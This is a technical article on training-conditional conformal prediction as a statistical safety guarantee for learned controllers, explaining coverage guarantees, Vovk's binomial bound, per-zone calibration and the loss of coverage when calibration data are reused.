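# Training-conditional conformal prediction as a safety guarantee for learned controllers

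## Learned controllers, test runs and conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a model's errors on held-out data to bound its errors on new data. Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik described an early form of it in 1998. Split conformal prediction, the variant engineers mostly use today, dates from 2002. The method assumes very little about the data and nothing about the model, not even that it is accurate. Control engineers adopted it because neural networks now steer cars and legged robots, and they need to quantify how often these machines will fail. A *safety certificate* states that the controller's failure probability is below a given value, with a given confidence.

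### Learned controllers and the limits of proof

A controller is a rule that maps what a machine senses to what it does next. In a *learned controller*, the rule, or a component it depends on, is learned from data. Reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical reward) and imitation of an expert both produce the rule directly, usually as a neural network, and engineers call the result a control policy. Other designs build the controller on a learned model of the machine's motion or a learned value function that rates how safe each state is.

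Most of these training methods do not guarantee that the result is safe. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) describes a system that switches from its ordinary controller to a learned "safe" policy when danger is near. According to the paper, this fallback policy is the best one available but has no safety guarantee of its own.

The traditional remedy is formal verification, a mathematical proof that the system meets its specification from every permitted starting point and under every permitted disturbance. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains why this often fails for learned controllers. Checking a property of a neural network is already NP-hard, which means that the worst-case computing time of every known algorithm grows very rapidly with the size of the problem.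 Complete methods, which find a proof whenever one exists, therefore scale poorly to large networks. Faster methods replace the network's true outputs with a larger set guaranteed to contain them, so they often fail to certify safe systems. Both problems get worse when the network is in a feedback loop, because its output affects its next input. Machines that steer by camera pose a more basic difficulty, since nobody has a usable equation for how a scene becomes an image.

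Verifying learned controllers is often infeasible but not impossible. Lindemann's survey lists successes on emergency braking systems and aircraft collision avoidance, and current verification tools such as α,β-CROWN handle networks built from the common ReLU and tanh units. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) combines verification with conformal prediction. It uses conformal prediction to bound the error of a learned model of the dynamics, then uses a verifier to check the states that the system could reach within that error.

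### From a run to a score

The statistical approach requires much less. The engineer needs no equations for the controller, the sensors or the surroundings, only the ability to operate the system and observe its behavior. A *run* (many papers write "rollout") is one complete trajectory under the controller, in simulation or on hardware.

To compare runs, the engineer gives each one a number, the *score*, which is higher for worse outcomes. For a robot that must avoid obstacles, a natural choice is the smallest distance to any obstacle during the run, with the sign reversed. A run that never came closer than 2 metres scores −2, a near miss at 10 centimetres scores −0.1, and a collision scores zero or more.

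Lindemann and colleagues do the same for a neural network that pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. The pole's angle must stay within 0.2 of upright and the cart within 4.5 of the origin for 228 time steps. They compute how much room remains before either limit at each step, take the smallest value over the run, and reverse its sign.

Each run gets one score, rather than one per time step, because the steps within a run are heavily dependent on one another. A robot that is too close to a wall now will probably be too close a tenth of a second later. Separate runs can be independent, as in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025), where every test run of a neural tracking controller gets its own random starting state and its own random disturbances.

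A score can also be binary, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. A binary score doesn't distinguish a comfortable pass from a near miss, but it is sometimes the only score available for a task. With binary scores, the natural question is how often the controller fails.

We use one example throughout. An engineer runs a finished controller N = 1000 times in simulation, with an independent draw of the starting state and disturbances for each run. The robot hits something in k = 5 of the runs. The controller's true failure probability b is the fraction of runs that would fail in an endless series. The engineer does not know b but can estimate it with the observed failure rate k/N, here 0.5%.

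### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Suppose the engineer wants a threshold that the score of the next run will probably not exceed. The largest score so far seems too cautious and the average too lax. Split conformal prediction picks a threshold by counting. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the general procedure, which for runs looks like this:

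1. Use the *training set* to fit the controller, along with any model that the score requires. From here on, both the controller and the formula for the score stay fixed.
2. Collect N further runs, the *calibration set*, which played no part in step 1, and compute the score of each.
3. Choose a significance level ε, say 0.2. Sort the N scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉ as the threshold. (The brackets mean "round up to a whole number".)
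4. The *prediction set* consists of every possible run whose score does not exceed the threshold.

In the textbook use of conformal prediction, a model predicts some quantity, the score is the gap between prediction and truth, and the prediction set is the interval given by the prediction plus or minus the threshold. For whole runs, the prediction set is all runs at least as good as the threshold.

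Take nine calibration runs with these invented scores, in metres and already sorted:

−2.4, −2.1, −1.9, −1.6, −1.3, −1.1, −0.8, −0.5, 0.1

With ε = 0.2 the position is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, and the eighth smallest score is −0.5. The prediction set therefore contains all runs in which the robot stays at least half a metre from every obstacle. The method guarantees that a tenth run will fall in a set constructed this way with probability at least 80%, though "probability" needs careful interpretation here. One of the nine runs ended in a collision, but its score is the largest of the nine, so it doesn't affect the threshold.

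A smaller ε requires more runs. With ε = 0.05 the position would be ⌈10 × 0.95⌉ = 10, but there are only nine scores. By convention the threshold is then infinite, so the prediction set contains every possible run and the guarantee holds trivially. A finite threshold requires N ≥ (1−ε)/ε, which means at least 4 runs for ε = 0.2, 19 for ε = 0.05 and 999 for ε = 0.001.

### Why the guarantee holds

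The proof relies only on the data being *exchangeable*, which means that shuffling them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so every order is equally likely. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, and they are the usual case in control. Exchangeable data need not be independent, however. For example, cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable, although each card changes the odds for the next.

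If the N calibration runs and the next run are exchangeable, so are their N+1 scores, because the same fixed formula produces each score. If no scores tie, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (smallest) to N+1 (largest).

The threshold is the r-th smallest calibration score, where r is (N+1)(1−ε) rounded up. The new score stays at or below the threshold exactly when fewer than r calibration scores lie below it, meaning that its rank among all N+1 scores is at most r. This happens with probability r/(N+1), which is at least 1−ε because r was rounded up. The +1 is there because the new run also takes a place in the ranking. In the small example, the eighth of nine calibration scores therefore covers a new run with probability exactly 8/10, not 8/9.

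Ties can only raise the probability. Without them it cannot exceed 1−ε + 1/(N+1), so the method is not secretly over-cautious either.

The argument does not depend on the shape of the distribution or the quality of the controller, though a reckless controller gets a bad threshold. It does require the calibration runs and the next run to be interchangeable. Runs used to train the controller are not interchangeable with new runs, because training has fitted the controller to them and their scores will tend to look too good. Simulator runs are also not interchangeable with runs on a real street if the two differ in ways that matter (a distribution shift).

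The guarantee is also an average, which is why it is called *marginal coverage*. The 80% averages over the draws of both the calibration set and the new run. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) states that the probability is not conditional on the analyst's particular calibration data or on the new case.

To check such a guarantee by experiment, Lindemann and colleagues set ε = 0.05 for the cart and pole and repeated the entire procedure 500 times, each time with a new calibration set and a new test run. With 100, 300 and 500 calibration runs, the test score stayed within the threshold in 95%, 95.6% and 95.2% of the repetitions, respectively. The threshold averaged about −0.113 in all three cases, so in a typical repetition the prediction set contained only runs in which the pole stayed within about 0.087 of upright, well inside its limit of 0.2.

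An engineer, however, has only one calibration set, and its threshold may cover far less than 95% of future runs. Marginal coverage permits this as long as the average coverage across calibration sets is at least 95%. *Training-conditional coverage*, which many control papers call "calibration-conditional", is the stronger guarantee about the coverage that the engineer's own set provides.

### Three questions that sound alike

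Much of the confusion over conformal certificates comes from treating three different questions as one.

Conformal prediction addresses whether the next run's score will fall below a threshold. In the running example with ε = 0.01, the threshold is the 991st score, since ⌈1001 × 0.99⌉ = 991. The five collisions occupy places 996 to 1000, so every run in the prediction set is safe. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) gives a similar marginal safety probability, (N−k)/(N+1). With N = 1000 and k = 5, this is 995/1001, or about 99.4%.

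**What fraction of all runs fail?** The answer is b, a fixed property of the controller and its test conditions. The 99% above applies to a threshold that changes with the data, so it doesn't show that b is at most 1%. If the same controller had produced twelve collisions in another batch of 1000, the 991st score would have been a collision. The prediction set would then have included collisions, and the next run could have crashed while still counting as covered. A conformal method returns a set meant to contain the next score, whereas a method that estimates b returns an interval meant to contain b. *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (Coppola and Mazo, 2025) centres its critique of several published safety certificates on this distinction.

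Neither a threshold for the average run nor a value for b establishes whether the controller is safe when the robot starts from a particular position and speed. Suppose all five collisions began in one corner of the starting region, and that only ten of the 1000 runs started there. The overall failure rate is 0.5%, but the rate from that corner is about one half.

When states vary continuously, no method can give a useful guarantee for every state separately without further assumptions. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if a method achieves coverage of 1−ε at every input, for every possible distribution, then its prediction set must include any given outcome with probability at least 1−ε. If the outcome is a real number, the prediction interval is infinitely long with at least that probability.

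The proof takes any state and any outcome, however implausible, and changes the data distribution so that this pair occurs with some tiny probability. A calibration set of ordinary size will almost certainly look the same as before. But the method must also be right under the changed distribution, so it has to allow for the implausible outcome under both.

The engineer can partly address this by dividing the starting region into a few zones and calibrating within each one. This gives a guarantee for each zone, provided that every zone has enough runs. Each guarantee still holds only on average over its zone, so a difficult corner of the region gets its own threshold only if the engineer makes it a separate zone.

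### What a confidence statement means

Answering the second question, about b, requires a different kind of statement. Five failures in 1000 runs do not show that b is 0.5%, or even that it is below 1%. If b were exactly 1%, a batch of 1000 runs would contain ten failures on average, but about 6.6% of such batches would contain five or fewer, and the engineer's batch may be one of them.

A confidence statement deals with this by describing how a rule performs over many imagined repetitions. A rule that converts the count k into an upper limit for b has 95% confidence if, whatever the true value of b, the limit is at or above b in at least 95% of all batches. The value of b stays fixed, while k and the limit change from batch to batch. The coverage must hold for every b because a rule that worked only for good controllers couldn't be used to find out whether a controller is good. Coppola and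 Mazo's definition also requires coverage for all values of b.

The 95% describes the rule that produces the limit, which gives a wrong limit at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that b lies below the limit computed from a particular batch. That limit is either right or wrong, and giving a probability for b would require a prior belief about b, as in Bayesian statistics.

Training-conditional coverage has the same structure, with one probability nested inside another, so it needs three small numbers, while the marginal guarantee needs only one. The notation below mostly follows Coppola and Mazo.

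| Symbol | Meaning | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| N | number of calibration or test runs | 1000 |
| k | number of those runs that failed | 5 |
| b | the controller's true failure probability | unknown |
| ε | significance level, which fixes the ordered score that becomes the threshold | ε = 0.01 selects the 991st |
| E | miscoverage tolerated: the largest acceptable chance that a new run falls outside the prediction set | the engineer's choice |
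| δ | error probability: the chance that the data set misleads and the guarantee fails | follows from N, ε and E |

In the marginal guarantee, ε both selects the threshold and gives the miscoverage. Other authors use different letters, and δ is the most likely to cause confusion. In Lindemann's survey, δ is the tolerated miscoverage and β is the chance that the calibration set is misleading.

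## What the training-conditional guarantee promises

The marginal guarantee suits someone who collects a new calibration set before every run. An engineer who certifies a controller collects one set, computes one threshold and applies it to every later run. If the calibration runs happened to be easy, the threshold is too low, and the error does not average out over further runs because they all use the same threshold.

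Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, noted that most of the theory until then dealt with an online setting, in which each outcome is added to the data before the next prediction. Machine learning applications more often calibrate once and then make many predictions. A regulator with certificates from a thousand manufacturers could still use a 95% average across them, but that average wouldn't help a manufacturer with an unlucky calibration set.

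### Vovk's theorem

Suppose the N calibration runs and all future runs are independent draws from one distribution. The engineer fixes ε and E in advance, then takes the ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉-th smallest score as the threshold. Vovk's theorem states that the prediction set misses at most a fraction E of new runs, except with probability at most

δ = P(Bin(N, E) ≤ J), where J = ⌊ε(N+1) − 1⌋.

Here Bin(N, E) is the number of heads in N independent tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability E, and J is the number of calibration scores ranked above the threshold. With N = 1000 and ε = 0.05, the threshold is the 951st smallest score and J is 49.

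Learning theorists call guarantees with two nested probabilities PAC, for "probably approximately correct". The theorem holds for every distribution and for every fixed training set, so the engineer can treat the trained controller as given. Vovk shows that the theorem follows from the classical statistics of tolerance regions, which are built from a sample to contain a stated share of a population.

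The guarantee has several names. Vovk wrote "training conditional" because he counted the calibration set as part of the training set. Control researchers keep the two sets apart and mostly write "calibration-conditional". *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the two terms mean the same thing. *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) uses "sample-conditional".

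All of these names slightly overstate the result, because the target coverage does not hold for every calibration set. The parameter δ cannot be zero because, as Long and colleagues explain, a finite sample never determines the tail of the distribution, so any finite threshold will be too low for some distribution that fits the data.

### The proof by counting

Assume first that the scores are continuous, so that no two are equal. Let q be the score that exactly a fraction E of all runs exceed. The engineer doesn't know q, but the proof requires only that q exists.

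1. The prediction set misses more than a fraction E of new runs exactly when the threshold lies below q.
2. The threshold has J calibration scores above it. It therefore lies below q exactly when at most J of the N calibration scores exceed q.
3. Each calibration score exceeds q with probability E, independently of the others. The number that do so follows the binomial distribution Bin(N, E).

The chance of a misleading calibration set is therefore P(Bin(N, E) ≤ J), which is the theorem's δ. This is an equality for continuous scores, so nobody can improve the formula for this threshold without assuming something about the distribution.

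If many runs tie at the score q, the fraction of runs at or above q may be larger than E. The threshold still lies below q only if at most J calibration scores are at or above q. A larger fraction makes this less likely, because each calibration score is more likely to be at or above q. In that case the formula overstates the risk, so it errs on the side of safety.

The count in step 2 uses a value of J that the data did not influence. Coppola and Mazo stress that the engineer must fix ε and E before anyone sees the scores. If the engineer picks ε because the resulting threshold looks good, the binomial formula no longer gives the chance of being misled.

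### How much coverage varies between calibration sets

For continuous scores, the same reasoning gives the whole distribution of coverage. Replacing each calibration score with the fraction of all runs that score no higher gives values uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the original distribution was. The coverage of the prediction set is the value for the threshold score, so it has the same distribution as the r-th smallest of N uniform random numbers, where r is the threshold's position in the sorted list of N calibration scores.

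Let l = ⌊(N+1)ε⌋, so that r = N+1−l. The r-th smallest of N uniform numbers follows a Beta(N+1−l, l) distribution, with density proportional to x^(N−l) (1−x)^(l−1). The exponents are the numbers of calibration runs below and above the threshold, respectively. The formula requires l ≥ 1, since otherwise the threshold is infinite.

With N = 1000 and ε = 0.05, the coverage follows a Beta(951, 50) distribution. Its mean is 951/1001, or 0.950, and its standard deviation is about 0.007. The coverage is below 0.938 for about one calibration set in twenty, and above 0.961 for about one in twenty. It falls short of 0.95 for 48% of calibration sets, so an engineer who assumes that the marginal guarantee holds for their particular threshold will be wrong that often, though usually by only about a percentage point.

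Small calibration sets are much less reliable. In the earlier example with nine runs, the eighth score covers 80% of new runs on average, but for about 7% of such calibration sets it covers fewer than 60%.

The standard deviation is roughly √(ε(1−ε)/N), so halving it takes four times as many runs. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) starts its study of online methods from the same rate. With t independent data points, coverage typically deviates from its target by order 1/√t.

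Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when scores can tie, the chance of coverage at or below any given level is no greater than under the Beta law. With binary scores, coverage is either 1−b, when the threshold is 0, or 1, when the threshold is 1 and the prediction set therefore contains every run.

Vovk illustrated the spread on a public data set of 4601 emails. He split it at random eight times, each time using 999 messages for calibration and 1000 for testing, with ε = 0.05. The error rates ranged from 4.1% to 7.7%. Some of this variation comes from the test sets, since an error rate measured on 1000 messages has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. The 7.7% is still higher than one would expect from eight splits, and Vovk reports that other random seeds usually gave fewer errors.

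Lindemann and colleagues describe a cleaner check, which is to draw many calibration sets, measure the coverage of each on its own large batch of test points, and compare a histogram of the results with the Beta curve. They did this for a robot that locates two targets with noisy sensors, using 500 calibration sets and 500 test points for each.

### Choosing a threshold for the stronger promise

To get 95% coverage with 95% confidence, the engineer sets E = 0.05 and δ = 0.05 and finds the largest J that satisfies the theorem. With N = 1000, P(Bin(1000, 0.05) ≤ 38) is 0.043 and P(Bin(1000, 0.05) ≤ 39) is 0.060, so the largest permitted J is 38. This corresponds to ε = 0.039, and the threshold is the 962nd score instead of the 951st.

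If the scores were spread evenly over three metres, neighbouring scores would be about 3 millimetres apart, so the eleven places needed for the stronger guarantee would add only about 3 centimetres of clearance.

Many papers use a cruder calculation. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its mean, gives

P(Bin(N, E) ≤ J) ≤ exp(−2N(E − J/N)²) for J ≤ NE.

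For the same guarantee, the inequality requires J ≤ 11, which means using the 989th score. Vovk's recipe based on the inequality rounds slightly differently and gives the 990th. The inequality is loose here because it allows for the largest variance a yes-or-no outcome can have, 0.25, whereas an event with probability 5% has a variance of 0.0475.

| Calibration runs N | Ordinary threshold, ε = 0.05 | Coverage that 19 in 20 calibration sets exceed | Exact threshold for 95% coverage with 95% confidence | Same promise by Hoeffding |
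|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96th | 0.911 | 99th | none |
| 1000 | 951st | 0.938 | 962nd | 989th |
| 10,000 | 9501st | 0.946 | 9537th | 9623rd |

The difference matters most when E is small, as it must be for a safety claim. The highest finite threshold is the largest calibration score. It covers less than 1−E of runs only if none of the N calibration runs fell in the worst fraction E, which happens with probability (1−E)^N. The exact method can therefore give the guarantee when (1−E)^N ≤ δ.

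Long and colleagues calculate the minimum number of runs needed at 95% confidence. For E = 0.05, the minimum is 59 runs with the exact method, 639 with Hoeffding's inequality and 343 with a Bernstein bound, which accounts for variance. For E = 0.001, the figures are 2,995, about 1.5 million and 17,119, respectively. Lindemann's survey gives the Hoeffding and Bernstein thresholds but refers readers elsewhere for the exact one, which requires a numerical search. A computer can do that search in a fraction of a second, so there is little reason to accept the looser thresholds.

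The training-conditional guarantee implies a marginal one. Long and colleagues prove that average coverage is at least (1−E)(1−δ), or 0.9025 here. Their bound assumes that an unlucky calibration set gives zero coverage, but the 962nd score actually covers 962/1001 of new runs on average, about 96%.

Distributionally robust optimization gives an alternative to the conformal threshold, one that guards against every distribution within a chosen distance of the observed data. It adds a fixed margin, in the units of the score, to the ordinary 95% quantile, whereas the conformal method moves up the list of scores. The robust threshold is finite for every N. But the margin that guarantees coverage is √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) divided by m, where m is a lower bound on the density of scores over their whole range, and the engineer rarely knows m.

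In the earlier example of 1000 scores spread evenly over three metres, the density is one third everywhere and the margin is 13 centimetres. If the density drops to a tenth of that anywhere, for example among the rare near-collisions, the margin grows to 1.3 metres. In practice users tune the margin, which voids the guarantee, so Long and colleagues recommend the conformal threshold as the default. They consider the alternative useful when runs are few and the score distribution has a long upper tail, because moving up a few ranks can then raise the threshold a lot.

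### Why the runs must be independent

Marginal coverage needs only exchangeable data, but the training-conditional guarantee needs independent draws. For example, shuffling a fixed list of 1001 runs makes them exchangeable. If we calibrate on the first 1000 with ε = 0.05, those runs determine the last one, so coverage conditional on them is either 1 or 0. Coverage averages 951/1001 over all shuffles, which satisfies the marginal guarantee, but it is zero for about one calibration set in twenty.

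Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore restrict their result to independent data. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) bases a small-sample correction on the Beta law, which it derives "under exchangeability", but the shuffled list is a counterexample to that derivation. Vovk raised the same caveat about his own email experiment, since shuffling a fixed data set makes it exchangeable but not necessarily independent.

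For a controller, whether the runs are independent depends on how the engineer generates them. A thousand runs on fifty road layouts, twenty per layout, provide at most fifty independent draws from the space of layouts. If the layout largely determines whether a run goes well, the effective N is closer to fifty than to a thousand.

The Beta law also requires the score formula to stay fixed while the calibration data are collected. Methods that reuse the training data, such as full conformal prediction and jackknife+, have no comparable guarantee without further assumptions.

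### Coverage at a particular state

A threshold that covers 95% of all runs may cover a much smaller share of those that start from a difficult state. In Vovk's email data, for example, the error rate averaged 5.75% over the eight splits, but it was 3.64% for legitimate email and 9.06% for spam. When he calibrated the two classes separately, the rates were 5.10% and 5.15%.

Vovk also proved an early version of the impossibility result for individual states, which shows that the obstacle is states with zero probability. If a robot always starts from one of six docking stations, the engineer can calibrate each station separately because it will appear many times in the calibration set. If the robot can start anywhere on a floor, no exact starting point recurs. Given this limit, *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) treats existing methods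 as ways to approximate coverage at each input.

Zones are the practical compromise. The counting proof also applies within each zone, because the runs that start there are independent draws from that zone's distribution. Suppose the engineer divides the floor into four zones, collects 250 runs in each, and sets each zone's threshold at its 246th smallest score. The chance that a given zone's coverage falls below 95% is then P(Bin(250, 0.05) ≤ 4), or about 0.46%, and the chance that this happens in any of the four zones is at most about 1.8%. Vovk advises keeping at least about 100 data points in a typical category.

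Duchi studies a more flexible threshold that varies with the state. Quantile regression fits this threshold so that about 95% of the calibration scores lie below it. The threshold has no Beta law, because it is not a single ranked score. Duchi proves that, with high probability over the calibration set, coverage is close to the target in all d chosen groups at once, even if the groups overlap. The shortfall in a group that makes up a fraction p of the runs is of order √(εd·log N/(pN)), plus a smaller term. Apart from logarithmic factors, no method of this type can do better in the worst case.

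These results describe how the error shrinks as N grows, but they are hard to turn into a certificate. The sharpest bounds contain a constant that Duchi does not specify. A simpler version has explicit constants, but for four equal zones and 1000 runs it subtracts more than 3 from the target coverage, so it guarantees nothing. Reducing the subtraction to 0.05 would take about nine million runs. For a few separate zones, the exact binomial count is far better.

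For a single threshold, Duchi's bound is also tighter than Hoeffding's. With 1000 runs and a target of 95%, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees coverage of at least 0.911 with 95% confidence, and Duchi's bound guarantees at least 0.929. Duchi omits the usual +1, so the threshold is the 950th score. The exact distribution of coverage for the same threshold gives 0.937.

*Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information* (2026) faces the same difficulty for a different reason. It uses extra information about the population to weight some calibration points more than others. Because the weights depend on the data, the new score's position in the list no longer determines its chance of being covered. The paper still proves training-conditional coverage, but it has to use concentration bounds, which limit how far sample averages differ from their true values, instead of an exact count.

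### What average coverage implies for most states

Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, examines how low coverage can be in individual states when average coverage is high. The simplest bound uses Markov's inequality. If the average miss rate over all states is 5%, then at most 10% of the states, weighted by how often they occur, can have a miss rate above 50%, because otherwise those states alone would push the average over 5%. The remaining states, at least 90%, have coverage of 50% or more. The bound assumes nothing about the distribution, but 50% coverage is too low for a safety case.

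The guarantee is weaker still for a single calibration set, because the average coverage is itself uncertain. Colombo bounds this average with Hoeffding's inequality. With 1000 runs and ε = 0.05, a random state then has coverage of at least 11%, with probability 85% over the draw of the state and the calibration set. Replacing the Hoeffding bound with the exact bound of 0.938 raises the 11% to 38%.

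Colombo's second bound uses Cantelli's inequality, which accounts for how much coverage varies from state to state. It can be tighter than the Markov bound when there is data on that variation, but without such data it is looser wherever either bound is informative. On four public data sets, none of them from control, Colombo estimated variances between 0.007 and 0.015. With a variance of 0.01 and average coverage of 95%, at least 90% of inputs have coverage of 65% or more, before any correction for using a single calibration set.

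The estimate needs additional data and a limit on its own error, which Colombo acknowledges no finite sample can guarantee without further assumptions. The variance is better suited to comparing two controllers or two scores than to certifying either. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) also offers ways to measure how far a method is from equal coverage at every input. An engineer can use these measurements to find regions of the state space that need their own zone and threshold. The exact guarantee for those zones then requires new calibration runs, because the engineer used the earlier ones to help draw the boundaries.

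## Calibrating on data already used for training or tuning

Every guarantee so far has required a score formula that the calibration data did not influence. This requirement is burdensome when each run takes an hour on a real robot, because a run held back for calibration cannot improve the controller. Engineers are therefore tempted to use the same runs for both purposes. Depending on how the data are reused, the loss of coverage ranges from a fraction of a percentage point to nearly all of it.

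### Where the proof breaks

Training on the calibration runs lowers their scores but doesn't change the new run's score, so the new score tends to rank near the top. Angelopoulos and colleagues conclude that a threshold taken from training scores will probably be too low.

In the extreme case, the model interpolates: it reproduces every training outcome exactly, as many large neural networks can. Suppose such a model predicts where a robot will be in one second, and the score is the distance between the predicted and actual positions. Every training score is zero, so the threshold is zero and the prediction set is a single point. Wheel slip and sensor noise give the actual position a continuous distribution, so the robot lands exactly on that point with probability zero, and the true coverage is 0% instead of the nominal 95%.

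The same problem can arise with a policy. If an engineer trains it on a fixed list of 1000 starting states and disturbances until no run on the list ends in a collision, those runs will include no failures, no matter how the policy behaves elsewhere.

For less flexible models, coverage falls gradually as flexibility increases. In ordinary linear regression with normally distributed inputs and noise, fitting d coefficients to N data points, with N large, makes the typical training error √(1−d/N) times the noise level. The typical error on a new point is the noise level divided by that same factor. A threshold based on training errors is therefore only 1−d/N times the correct size. A nominal 95% threshold covers 92% of new points with one coefficient for every ten data points, 67% with one for every two, and 16% with nine for every ten.

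How well training errors predict future errors depends on how much the prediction at a point changes when that point is added to the training set (Liang and Barber, 2023, *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods*). For most regression algorithms this change is large, so training errors are a poor guide to future errors and conformal prediction is needed.

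Split conformal prediction avoids the problem if the training set is independent of the calibration data and the new point. For marginal coverage, Angelopoulos and colleagues assume only that the calibration data and the new point are exchangeable given the training set. This holds if the engineer splits an exchangeable pool at random. However, the split must keep each run whole, because neighbouring time steps in a run are almost identical.

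### Tuning a few parameters on the calibration set

In a milder and more common form of reuse, the engineer trains a model on separate data, then adjusts part of the score, such as the relative weight of position and speed errors, to get the tightest threshold on the calibration runs. The score formula then depends on those runs through a single number.

*Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures how reusing tuning data for calibration affects coverage. It defines the *coverage gap* as the absolute difference between the target coverage 1−ε and the actual average coverage. The *tuning bias* is the coverage gap when the same data are used for tuning and calibration, minus the gap when tuning has its own data set.

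Their main theorem considers every parameter value λ and every threshold t. For each pair, it compares the fraction of calibration scores at or below t with the true probability that a new score is at or below t. Let R be the largest difference over all pairs. For independent data,

coverage gap ≤ E[R] + ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉/N − (1−ε),

where E[R] is the average of R over calibration sets. The remaining terms come from rounding, amount to at most 2/N, and are there without any tuning. The theorem has to consider the worst pair because the engineer chooses λ after seeing the data, and may choose exactly the value for which the calibration scores are most misleading. Since R also limits the shortfall for each individual calibration set, the same argument can give a training-conditional bound.

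If the engineer chooses from a list of M values, the tuning bias is at most √(ln(2M)/(2N)) + 1/√(2N ln(2M)). With N = 1000 calibration runs, this bound is 5.2 percentage points for ten values and 6.1 for a hundred, so a longer list raises it only slightly. But the bound is still 4.5 points for a single value, where there is nothing to tune and the true bias is zero. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are not tight.

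For a short list, Vovk's theorem gives a much better answer. Suppose the engineer writes down ten possible weights before collecting the calibration runs. The theorem applies to each weight separately, so the chance that any of the ten thresholds covers too little is at most ten times the chance for a single threshold. For 95% coverage with 95% confidence and 1000 runs, this moves the threshold from the 962nd score to the 968th. The engineer may then pick any of the ten weights for any reason. Choosing among several finished controllers requires a similar correction, which the next section describes.

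For a parameter with d continuous dimensions, Zeng and colleagues give a bound of C√((d+1)/N), with an unspecified constant C. The bound can't hold for every score, although they state it for any such parameter space. One counterexample is the score sin(λx), where λ is the parameter and x is a continuously distributed measurement. For almost any data set, some very large λ puts every calibration score close to −1, while new scores remain spread between −1 and 1. Tuning this one parameter for the lowest threshold therefore destroys the coverage. Counting parameters is reasonable when the score depends on them simply, for example as weights in a sum, but it is a poor guide to the flexibility of a neural network.

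The experiments used image classifiers built on ResNet-18, a standard network. CIFAR-100 has 100 image classes and ImageNet has 1000. The table lists the tuning bias in percentage points, with 2500 calibration images for CIFAR-100 and 5000 for ImageNet.

| What the calibration data tune | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling: one number shared by all classes | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Vector scaling: two numbers per class | 1.13 | 6.63 |
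| Final network layer, fine-tuned for small prediction sets | 5.5 | 21.3 |
| The same, but forced to preserve the ranking of classes | 0.04 | 0.02 |

With a 90% target, as in their other experiments, a bias of 21.3 points would reduce coverage to about 69%. The last row shows that the number of parameters does not determine the bias by itself, since constraining their effect removes nearly all of it. In the simplest case, tuning rescales all scores without changing their order, so it cannot change the prediction set.

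More calibration data also reduce the bias. For vector scaling on ImageNet, increasing the number of images from 6,000 to 10,000 roughly halved it, whereas the √(1/N) bound falls by only 23%.

These results justify tuning one or two numbers on the calibration set when the target is 90% coverage and approximate coverage is good enough. They are less reassuring for safety. A bias of 0.14 percentage points is trivial next to a 10% miss rate, but it is larger than the total miss rate allowed if the engineer tolerates only 0.1%. The experiments do not show how the bias behaves at such small values of ε. The experiments also measured average coverage, not the coverage that a particular calibration set provides.

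### Methods that reuse the training data by design

Several conformal methods use all the data for both purposes and still have a marginal guarantee. *Full conformal prediction* restores the symmetry by training on the new point as well. Its outcome is unknown, so the method tries every possibility. For the model that predicts a robot's next position from its current state x, the procedure is:

1. Choose a candidate position y and add the pair (x, y) to the N data points.
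2. Train the model on all N+1 points.
3. Keep y if the model's error at (x, y) is no larger than the ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉-th smallest error on the other N points.
4. Repeat for every candidate y. The prediction set contains those that remain.

When y is the true outcome, all N+1 points have been treated the same way, so average coverage is at least 1−ε. This requires exchangeable data and a training algorithm that is unaffected by their order. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, meets the second condition if it draws data points uniformly at random.

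With this repair, the interpolating model fits every candidate perfectly, so no candidate has a larger error than the other data points, and the prediction set contains every possible position. This set is valid but too large to be useful, whereas the naive threshold gave a precise answer that was always wrong. The main practical obstacle is computation, because the method retrains the model for every candidate on a fine grid and repeats the whole process for each new state.

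*Jackknife+* needs only N trainings. For each data point i, it trains a model on the other points and records that model's error R_i on point i. At a new state, each model i gives an interval, which is its prediction plus or minus R_i. The final interval runs from roughly the ε quantile of the N lower ends to the 1−ε quantile of the N upper ends.

The guaranteed average coverage is 1−2ε, although actual coverage is usually close to 1−ε. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the factor of 2 cannot be removed without further assumptions. The older jackknife, which centres its interval on one model trained on all the data, has no comparable guaranteed minimum, and they construct a case in which its coverage is zero.

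*Cross-validation+*, or CV+, divides the data into K equal groups called folds and trains K models, each without one fold. It computes each data point's error using the model trained without that point's fold. With 1000 data points, ten folds and ε = 0.05, the formula given by Angelopoulos and colleagues guarantees average coverage of about 88%.

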